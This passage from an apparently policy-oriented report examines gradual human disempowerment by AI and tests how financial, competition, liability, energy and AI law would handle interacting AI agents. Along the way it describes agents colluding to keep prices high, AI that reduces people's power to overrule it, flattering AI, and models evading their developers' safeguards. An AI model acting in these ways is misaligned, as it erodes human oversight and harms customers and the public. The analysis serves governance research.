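He does not show his working, and a simple model gives a smaller loss. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the party's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900. Its share therefore falls to about 69 percent of what it was. (A fall by half would follow if everyone spent 1 or 5 percent of their whole wealth, instead of their income, in each of about seventeen rounds of growth.)

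Either figure supports his point. The party has spent five times the usual share of its income on itself and is still thousands of times richer than when it started. In the simple model, the economy would have to grow by a factor of about 3 × 10⁴⁹ before the party's share fell to a hundredth of its original size.

The calculation assumes that both parties earn the same return on what they save, which Critch's boards doubt. If supervising its AI systems reduced the party's growth rate by 5 percent, its share would fall to 44 percent of its starting value. If supervision halved the rate, the party would grow only 83-fold and its share would fall below 1 percent of its starting value. Supervision could therefore reduce the party's share far more than spending on living well would.

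The party also has to keep what it owns. Christiano names war and insecure property rights as the likelier ways for competition to do harm. The party must also control how its agents invest its money, or it will own the wealth only in name. The supply of some necessities, such as farmland, does not grow with the economy, so a party with half its former share of all wealth may be able to buy only half as much farmland, however many robots it can afford. Taxes would work in the other direction, since governments usually transfer much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

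Critch argued that losses could be bigger because simple goals such as "produce more" are easier to agree on than human values. The parts of rival societies that pursue production might therefore cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for an example and argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese competitor would lose business, so competition would eliminate such sharing. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but companies that cared about people could make the same deal. Christiano's argument is stronger here. But even on his numbers, a company would lose to competitors that run twice as fast because nobody supervises them. Whether governments would let things go that far is a separate question, and Carl Shulman doubted that they would in the same discussion.

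### When society no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from companies to society as a whole. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. AI that replaces people would remove this dependence, which is easy to overlook because it has always existed, and losing it would weaken people's explicit control too.

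Companies pay wages because they need workers, and wages let households influence what companies produce. If automated factories and data centres came to buy nearly all the power in the region of the twenty electricity companies, those companies would have little reason to satisfy households, and households without wages could not easily outbid a factory.

Culture has always depended on people to create and pass on ideas, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can produce and exchange ideas without suffering the consequences of those ideas. Beliefs that are bad for people could then spread more easily, including the belief that people should hand over decisions to AI as fast as possible.

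States depend on people for taxes, administration and armed force, and soldiers and officials can refuse to obey. David Duvenaud said in a podcast interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." In their paper, Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues compare the future they fear to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens.

Together, the three systems can weaken people's influence. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that gets its revenue from those companies has reason to agree. Culture can then make the arrangement seem natural. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and aligning each one with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that it could end in human extinction.

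A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared in the proceedings of a leading machine learning conference in 2025. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### Whether everyone would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. Workers may lose their wages, he argues, but the income will go to human owners of capital. Owners can have AI systems invest for them, and governments can tax what the AI systems earn. People with money will also decide which culture sells. The perhaps few dozen leaders of the biggest states and AI companies, if they had truthful AI advisers, would see their own loss of power coming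 and could agree to prevent it. Davidson guesses that, if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes very rough, so the factor of ten indicates only which outcomes he thinks are more likely.

Kulveit replied that the important AI systems will serve institutions, and that the people nominally in charge of an institution often serve it more than it serves them. British tax collectors still work in the king's name, but he no longer decides what they collect or how the government spends it. Ownership is a weak protection because it depends on state enforcement. Consumers also cannot guide culture if culture forms their preferences.

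The royal example supports Kulveit's argument less than it seems to because, as another commenter pointed out, English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, which people could hardly have failed to notice. One of Kulveit's co-authors noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so ordinary savers could miss the greatest gains. But such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much, which suggests that wealth would be concentrated among some people, not that no human would have any.

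Davidson's critique is stronger against the claim that everyone would lose power than against the process itself. He tried to build the best case for total disempowerment and found it more persuasive than he had expected. In his version, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete to sell AI that flatters its users. People come to prefer systems that play down long-term risks, and accept that AI may pursue its own aims. Those who object deploy less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. This scenario still requires somewhat misaligned AI, and he doubts that such AI would stay only slightly misaligned while millions of AI systems worked on improving alignment.

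If a few hundred people kept power indefinitely, this would not strictly count as a catastrophe through permanent loss of human control, but for everyone else the difference might be small. A regulator should not wait to learn which outcome is coming, because the early signs would be much the same.

### Whether people would resist

A gradual process should leave time to respond, and Davidson thinks much of the work can wait until the problem is clearer. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, agrees that people would react. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. History gives more reason to expect protest movements, political conflict and sudden reversals, some of which could begin merely because people expect powerful AI.

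This is a gap in the argument, but people need leverage to resist effectively. A strike barely affects a factory that does not depend on workers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would accept that people may keep the vote but would doubt that it still had much effect. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which, by 2049, elections continue but representatives mostly approve what AI systems recommend, and visible emergencies keep drawing attention away from people's slow loss of influence. This scenario is not evidence, though governments do often put off dealing with problems that develop slowly.

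Reducing competition might not be enough to keep people in control either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the same loss of control for a single AI system with no rivals. A system that tries to improve people's welfare could treat their power to overrule it as an obstacle and reduce that power, leaving them with formal authority but no real influence. If this is right, a monopoly would remove the competitive pressure on boards, but they could still lose their influence over the system.

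Competition may also favour people for longer than it does in these stories. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which people and AI systems form competing companies. Copies of one AI model have the same weaknesses, while people have different ones, so a well-chosen human team can beat more capable AI. This result is theoretical, and companies could respond by mixing several AI models. However, Ross and colleagues found that different models make similar trading errors, so mixing them might help less than companies hope.

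### Measuring the loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators for each part of society. All of them could mislead, as the last column shows.

| Area | What to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income; the share of major company decisions that AI makes; how much AI spends without supervision | A director may approve every decision without reading any |
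| Culture | The share of popular content that AI produces; how many people have close relationships with AI | A person may use AI to express their own ideas |
| State | The complexity of laws; the role of AI in courts, policy and security; whether votes still change outcomes | Laws were hard to read long before AI |

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for distortion, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A company competing for customers could therefore select for the harm by keeping whatever they like best. However, the study measured potential for harm within individual conversations, and its link to society-wide loss of control is still a hypothesis.

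*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal index of disempowerment for a person who relies on an AI adviser. The index is what the person could originally have achieved alone minus what they can now expect to achieve, with both judged by their original goals. If the first is 60 and the second is 45, the index is 15. A good adviser would make it negative. The index does not yet cover advisers that change what people want, which is the main danger in culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral toward loss of human control starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else.

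People can rely on AI without losing control to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence with no realistic way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective ability to set and reset its goals. A single assessment cannot show whether that ability is fading. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests following the same systems over time, and warns that people may give up authority before anyone detects the loss.

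The electricity companies could track how often staff overrule their agents, but a fall in that rate would be ambiguous. If it fell from one decision in ten to one in a thousand over five years, the agents might have improved, or the staff might have stopped checking. The market operator could find out which by adding deliberately bad offers to the review queue, with a safeguard to keep them out of the market. If staff caught nine in ten of these offers in the first year and two in ten in the fifth, the companies would be losing control, even if profits were at a record high.

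The operator could also measure how hard it would be to return to human trading by having people run the trading desks for one day a year. It could record how many offers arrived late and how much extra the power cost. If the companies needed two hours to take over in the first year and two days in the fifth, human control would be getting harder to restore. A company that tried this alone would lose money to its rivals, so the operator would have to require all twenty to do it on the same day.

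## Testing what financial, competition and liability law already covers

A market operator can order twenty rival companies to trade by hand for a day because they accepted its rules when they joined the market. Ordinary law backs those rules, though most of it predates AI agents. The strongest case that such law is enough comes from finance, where programs have traded with each other for decades and regulators have rewritten the rules after some expensive failures.

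### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling that day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) valued them at over $4 billion. The firm's selling program had no limit on price or time.

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes how buy orders fell on the day of the crash. Berman worked on the investigation for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. In the morning, buyers had standing orders for about 100,000 contracts. By 2:40 p.m., orders for only 15,000 were left, and about four minutes later there were roughly 1,000. The price fell 5 percent in five minutes.

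FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the firm's program kept selling until 2:51. Hundreds of individual shares and funds reached their lowest prices, some a penny or less, while the futures contract was already recovering. Procter & Gamble was down 23 percent in one minute and 36 percent in the next, then rose more than 25 percent within five minutes. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, therefore gives the pause too much credit when it says the resulting rally restored order in the share markets too.

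Shares fell so far because many firms that normally stood ready to buy had switched off their programs. Some had reached their own risk limits, and others stopped because they could not tell whether the prices they saw were real or a data error. Each firm's pause was sensible, but the pauses came at different times and together removed the buyers. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people can't see.

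The institutions of 2010 did well on some of the five coverage questions and badly on others. Between them, two federal agencies had authority over the main parties. Everyone could see prices collapse, but finding out why took much longer. Investigators assembled the futures data in a few weeks because one exchange held all of it, but a dedicated team needed three months to combine the share data from many exchanges. Even then, they analysed the data minute by minute, although firms traded in thousandths of a second. Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the futures market that day, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

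The only intervention made in time was automated. The main remedy came after the close, when exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before that period. An early SEC count put the number of affected securities at 286. Cancelling worked because a share trade is an entry in a ledger, so the same remedy would not be available for a blackout.

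### Knight Capital and the controls on each firm

On 1 August 2012, an error in installing new code at a single broker, Knight Capital, set off a defective old function that could not recognise when it had filled an order. SEC (2013) reports that in 45 minutes the system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, another of its systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

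The SEC's market access rule already covered this. Since 2010, it had required brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders above preset financial limits, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3 percent of Knight's loss, so other brokers probably learned more from the loss than from the penalty.

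EU law goes further in one respect, requiring investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Controls like these would help an electricity company whose agent started sending thousands of senseless offers. They would do little about fifteen agents that misread the same forecast, because each agent's offers could be correctly formed, within its limits and ordinary in size.

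### How trading halts work, and whether they help

After the flash crash, regulators made trading pauses uniform. The first version stopped trading in a share for five minutes on every US exchange if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010). Exchanges later switched to moving price bands. Nobody can trade outside the band, and trading pauses only if the price stays at the band's edge, so a price can recover without a pause.

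A separate rule halts trading across the whole market. JD Supra lists three thresholds, based on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that equivalent limits apply to share futures, so a fall should no longer continue in one market while the other is closed. The 2010 flash crash did not trigger a market-wide halt because the lowest threshold was then 10 percent and the main index fell by about 9.

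During a halt, traders can check whether news is true, find money and submit new orders. The exchange then reopens with an auction that sets a single price.

The best evidence on market-wide trading halts comes from March 2020, when the pandemic set off four in ten days. All US exchanges stopped trading under common rules, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that people bought more of the worst-hit shares. It concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that selling pressure eased after the halts, and that traders held back just before a halt rather than rushing to sell.

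China had the opposite experience in 2016. The authorities suspended its trading halts after four days, and critics blamed the halts for panic selling (BloombergQuint, *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*). The design may explain much of the difference. The Chinese thresholds were 5 and 7 percent, so after the first halt traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling for the rest of the day.

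Well-designed halts therefore seem to help, though nobody can observe how March 2020 would have gone without them, and the exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules. How well halts would work on AI agents is uncertain. A halt helps when people use the time to reconsider, but fifteen agents with the same model and the same false information might just reach the same conclusion again.

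### What the Bank of England thinks is missing

For years, the Bank of England maintained that its existing rules could handle AI. In April 2026, it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it was testing whether AI agents would herd, or all sell together, under stress (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In June, its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, went further in *Agents of change* (2026), warning that agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify a sell-off, especially if their objectives drift from those their owners set.

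Regulators have mostly checked whether each firm uses its models well. Breeden wants them to also check whether anyone can observe and contain what all the models do together. She raises the possibility of market-wide kill switches for faulty AI, and of building public goals into agents' objectives. She says current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action. For agents that shop and pay, she says it is unsettled how a customer authorises many purchases at once and who bears the cost of a mistaken or fraudulent one.

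In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers read the speech as a possible shift towards rules written for AI. Breeden said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed", and that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. Even so, her doubt about the existing rules carries weight because the Bank knows them well and had long defended them.

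The speech does not dwell on one strength of those rules. Under British law, named senior managers at a bank answer for their part of the business, whatever software it runs. If one bank's agent misbehaves, the regulator knows which manager to question. But if forty banks' agents all sell at the same time, there are forty managers to question, and each may be able to show that their own agent did nothing unreasonable.

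### Why parallel pricing is usually lawful

Competition law protects customers from agreements between sellers much better than from high prices. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. The EU's equivalent, Article 101, also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination, but still lets companies respond intelligently to what their competitors do.

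Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One raises its price by five cents, and the owner of the other sees the sign and does the same. Drivers pay more, but neither owner has broken the law if each decided alone. If they had agreed on the increase first, both could go to prison in the United States.

Donald Turner, who later ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division, defended this distinction in 1962. He argued that a court that prohibited parallel pricing would have to either order sellers to ignore their rivals' prices, which would be irrational, or set the prices itself. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that a seller who raises a price expecting rivals to follow is in effect making an offer, which rivals accept by following. Courts have mostly sided with Turner.

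Turner's argument is weaker for software. A judge cannot make a station owner forget a rival's price sign, but could order a company to use an agent that does not read its rivals' price history. Current law still requires an agreement or something close to one, though, and agents can coordinate prices without one.

### What RealPage and the new state laws changed

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential data on their rents and vacancies and that the software used the pooled data to help them all charge more. The alleged agreement was the arrangement with RealPage, so the landlords did not need to talk to each other.

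A settlement that the department proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and would let it train its models on such data only if the data was at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate case, landlords agreed to pay renters more than $141 million.

New York and California then changed their laws. New York prohibited landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses several landlords' data. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also lets plaintiffs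 start a case with less evidence of an agreement.

These changes make it harder to hide a cartel inside shared software. Other arrangements are more difficult to reach:

- **Shared software without pooled secrets.** In 2025, a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. Buying the same product did not by itself restrain competition between the hotels.
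- **Separate agents that learn to keep prices high.** If two companies independently deployed agents like those in the pricing experiments of Fish and her co-authors, a prosecutor would struggle to find an agreement.

If the electricity market were in California, the model that fifteen companies share might well count as a common pricing algorithm, because it uses market prices that competitors help to set. But a claimant would still have to show an agreement or coercion, and there is neither when each company independently picked the best model on sale.

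### Who is liable for what an agent does

Customers who suffer a loss can also sue for damages. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) examines what the common law of agency can contribute. This law covers people who act for others, such as lawyers for clients or directors for companies. It requires a human agent to stay within the authority the principal gave, pass on important facts and put the principal's interests first.

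The principal is liable for harm the agent wrongfully causes while acting within its authority. The principal is also liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent if the harm was foreseeable. An electricity company that hired a trader with a record of fraud and never checked the trader's work could be liable even if it ordered nothing improper.

Kolt treats agency law as a source of principles and does not apply it directly to AI agents, which are not legal persons. Several of its tools also work less well on AI agents. Bonuses and the threat of prison do not motivate software. Agents may act too fast for people to supervise, and switching one off can be costly if the business depends on it. Agency law also developed mainly to deal with disloyalty, while an AI agent often fails because it cannot do the job.

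If agency law were applied naively, a company might reduce its liability by leaving its AI agent unsupervised, because a principal's liability depends partly on how much control it has over the agent. Kolt suggests instead assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. That could often be the developer, which can test and alter the model.

General law handles some of these risks well, because its duties bind a company whatever tools it uses. In 2024, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for wrong advice its chatbot had given a bereaved passenger about refunds. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal did not need a theory of machine agency, because a company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. AI agents can also log everything they do, which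 gives a court better evidence than most human witnesses could. Existing law looks adequate when one company's agent harms one identifiable victim.

### A blackout that no single company caused

Liability is much harder to decide when many reasonable actions combine to cause harm. In the earlier example, the region had 100 megawatts to spare, but fifteen agents each held back 7, leaving it 5 short. If any one of them had sold its power, there would have been no shortage. Each company therefore meets the usual legal test of causation, which is that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's actions.

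Now suppose each agent holds back 8 megawatts. Together they withhold 120, and the region is 20 short. If any one company had withheld nothing, the region would still have been 12 short, so every company can truthfully say that its own decision made no difference to whether there was a shortage. The shortage is four times as large as before, yet the usual test no longer identifies anyone as its cause.

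Courts have already held factories liable for polluting a stream together even though no single factory's waste would have done the damage. In 1980, California's supreme court let a woman sue the manufacturers of a drug that had harmed her, even though she could not prove which one had made the pills her mother took. Each manufacturer's liability would be proportional to its market share. A court could similarly make each electricity company pay a fifteenth of the damage.

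Besides causation, a claimant who alleges negligence has to show that each company acted unreasonably. That would be difficult, because a careful company would save power for an hour when a good model predicts greater need. Each company would also argue that it could not have foreseen fourteen others doing the same, since nobody had told it which model they used. That argument would be weaker for any blackout after the first.

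The cost of suing can also deter claims. If the blackout cost 200,000 households $150 each, the total would be $30 million, but no household would hire a lawyer to recover $150 unless many could sue together. Courts also limit claims after blackouts because they fear ruining the supplier. In 1985, New York's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout, because the utility's customer for the lighting there was his landlord.

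### What energy law adds for the twenty traders

Electricity's own market rules fill part of the gap that competition law leaves. The EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets, known as REMIT, has explicitly covered algorithmic trading since a 2024 revision. Its definition includes any computer program that decides the price, quantity or timing of an order with little or no human involvement, which describes the traders' agents. Companies must test and monitor such systems, set trading limits, tell regulators that they trade this way, and keep the systems from placing erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. REMIT also bans manipulation, which can include withholding power to push up its price.

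The US federal energy regulator relies more on a general ban on fraud and manipulation, under which it has to show that a company acted intentionally or recklessly. The ban can work against schemes devised by people. In 2013, a unit of JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million over its bidding in electricity markets. The ban would be harder to use against a company whose AI agent had learned to withhold power without anyone's knowledge.

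American electricity market operators can limit the prices generators ask for without proving intent. PJM, which runs the country's largest power market, checks whether an area short of transmission capacity could meet demand without its three most important suppliers. If not, PJM can replace their offers with ones based on cost. Without three of the twenty electricity companies, the other seventeen could supply only 935 of the 1,000 megawatts, so the region would fail a test of this kind. Generators that cost $40 to run could not then insist on $90, whether they had colluded, learned to avoid undercutting each other or seen an opportunity. This rule would not make a company offer power it was holding back, so US markets also require many generators to offer the power they have available.

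Electricity operators can suspend trading without cutting off power. In June 2022, Australia's operator suspended the national spot market for more than a week. A price cap had made some plants unprofitable to run, and their owners had withdrawn them, so the operator ordered them to generate and arranged compensation later. Unlike a stock exchange, an electricity operator has to keep supply going while trading is suspended, so it needs people who know which power stations to call and have the legal authority to command them.

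The table puts the five questions to three possible failures in the region, assuming that it has the best of these rules.

| Question | One agent sends thousands of faulty offers | Agents learn to withhold power without an agreement | Fifteen agents save power because of one false forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over all parties? | Yes | Yes | Over the companies, but perhaps not the model's developer |
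| Would it see the failure? | Yes, at once | Probably, by comparing offers with costs | It would see the shortage but not the reason |
| Could it identify who is responsible? | Yes | It could identify the companies, but hardly prove intent | Only as a group |
| Could it act in time? | Yes, with automatic limits | Yes, if offer limits are automatic | Only if it can order plants to run within minutes |
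| A remedy that works? | Fines and damages | Cost-based offers | Partial compensation |

Energy law does well in the middle column because it regulates offers directly. Most industries have no similar rules, so the same agents could do more harm selling fertiliser or hotel rooms than electricity.

### Where this law stops

Financial, competition and liability law handles fraud, trading losses and one company's faulty software well, and it can halt a single market when prices move too sharply. It is much less reliable when a failure spreads from one market to another. The five-second pause of 2010 covered one futures contract, but the disruption had already reached shares. US regulators could fix that gap because both markets were in one country and traded closely related things. A faulty update to a widely used model might affect electricity, freight and banking in the same hour, in several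 countries. Each regulator would see its own part of the failure and have no power to halt the rest.

Damages also deter a company less once the harm exceeds what it owns. Suppose one of the electricity companies has $50 million in assets, and a fault in its agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 million a year would be worth fifty times its price to the region, but the company would lose money by buying it. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but only up to the amount insurers could pay.

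## Testing what AI laws and company safety rules already cover

AI-specific rules are meant to make companies take precautions before anyone is harmed. Most apply to the developers of the most powerful models, so they could fill a gap in energy law, which gave the market operator authority over the twenty electricity companies but perhaps not over the developer of the model that fifteen of them shared.

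How much a rule helps with interacting agents depends on what it regulates.

| Rule | What it regulates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | A model | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | A system with a particular purpose | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | A model and its developer | In force since January 2026 |
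| New York's RAISE Act | A model and its developer | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | A service offered to the public | In force since August 2023 |

None of these rules makes the interaction between systems its main object, though some of them touch on it.

### What the EU requires of model developers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for models on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, a copy of the Act's definitions as amended in 2026, describes this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

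These developers must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The duties began in August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could not demand information or access to a model, or seek a recall, until a year later. There has been little time to see how firmly it will use these powers.

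The developer and the Commission could disagree about the words "specific to". A much weaker model could have made the bad price forecast that misled the fifteen electricity agents, and the mistake was dangerous because fifteen companies relied on one model. The developer could therefore argue that the risk came from the model's popularity, not its advanced capabilities. The Commission could answer that nobody would let a weaker model trade electricity unsupervised. Both arguments seem reasonable.

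A voluntary code of practice offers developers one way to comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which applies to developers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Developers that sign still have to consider the software that customers are likely to build the model into. Meta refused to sign in 2025. It is still bound by the Act but can show compliance in another way.

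The code lists interaction as a possible source of systemic risk. Its examples include a model's tendencies to collude, miscoordinate or come into conflict with other AI systems, which closely match Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes. It also lists "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" separately.

However, the code distinguishes sources of risk from the risks themselves. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, such as major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure. A developer should therefore ask whether its model's interactions could bring down a power grid, but the developer is the first to judge whether that is a systemic risk.

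The code's version of "loss of control" also concerns people's ability to direct, change or shut down a model. This fits Critch's production web badly, because each company in the web might be able to shut down its own model but would lose its business to a rival if it did.

Testing has a similar limit. Developers must test with tools and surrounding software that match what customers are expected to use, and in most cases must bring in independent evaluators. An evaluator could meet this requirement by testing one agent with a simulated trading account. Testing fifteen copies that trade for different companies would be more informative but more expensive.

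In 2025, the experts who led the drafting had doubts about enforcement. They assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, and warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the safety unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to grow to 100 people, and wrote that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. The amending law of 2026 calls for adequate staff but does not set a number.

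### Whether incident reports would reveal a shared failure

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain kinds of harm. Because indirect causes count, a developer whose agent interacts with other systems cannot avoid reporting merely by pointing out that those systems contributed.

The code sets a deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

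| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The six o'clock shortage is serious but reversible, so the two-day deadline would probably not apply. If a patient died because a home ventilator lost power, the developer would have ten days.

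But first the developer has to find out. It might see fifteen customers ask its model about evening prices without knowing how much power each one held back. The market operator would know about the missing power but not that the customers shared a model. The code tells developers to check news and police reports and to make it easy for customers to report problems, so a diligent developer might connect the missing power to its model. It would have less information if customers ran the model on their own computers.

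Now suppose the fifteen companies use five models, and all five respond to the same false weather forecast. Each developer might conclude that its model reacted sensibly to bad data and decide not to report. The AI Office would be unusually well placed to notice a failure that no single developer caused, but only if each developer reported its part.

Collusion is even less likely to appear in these reports. If the electricity agents learned to keep prices high, households would overpay, but that loss is hard to fit into any of the categories of harm.

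The rules fit the attack on Hugging Face much better, because OpenAI ran all the agents and held their records, and the code applies during development as well as after release. The five-day deadline for serious cyber breaches could therefore cover a similar future attack, even by an unreleased model. *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) describes how the Hugging Face attack prompted calls for better regulation.

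### Why the EU's rules for AI systems may miss the traders

The Act also regulates systems built on these models. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers its definitions of systems and models broad enough to cover them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

Systems that the Act classifies as high-risk will need risk management, records and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

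Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the delay only gave the EU more time, though her main objection is that the Act demands too much.

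Even in 2028, the electricity agents might not count as high-risk. For critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers "safety components". A system can qualify if its purpose is to prevent harm to people or property, but the European Union's amendment makes clear that optimising performance or automating a task is not enough. An agent that trades for profit would not qualify this way.

A component can also qualify as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. But each mistaken agent holds back only 7 of the region's 100 spare megawatts, so no agent's failure is dangerous on its own. If regulators judge each component separately, they could correctly decide that none of the fifteen qualifies.

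The only other mention of interaction in the definitions is under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. However, this covers only uses outside a system's intended purpose, and the electricity companies used their agents to trade, which was their intended purpose.

Supervision would also be split between the AI Office, which supervises the models, and national authorities, which remain responsible for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. After the six o'clock shortage, the AI Office might examine the shared model while a national authority examined the companies that used it.

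### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a risk counts as catastrophic if "a single incident" could kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through autonomous crime, loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction.

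Suppose the electricity agents caused a blackout that killed 60 people by saving power for a more profitable hour. The death toll would be high enough for the law's definition, but saving power is not on its list of crimes, so the blackout would fall outside the definition if the agents were still under their owners' control. Twenty separate blackouts that killed three people each would also fall outside it, because the deaths would not come from one incident.

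The definition is better suited to a single cyberattack carried out by many agents. It only requires the model to have made a material contribution. But harm that builds up through thousands of ordinary business decisions has no single incident to report.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of incident: harmful tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that results in harm, loss of control that causes harm, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. If each agent does exactly what its owner wants, its behavior is unlikely to fit any of these categories, however badly the agents behave as a group.

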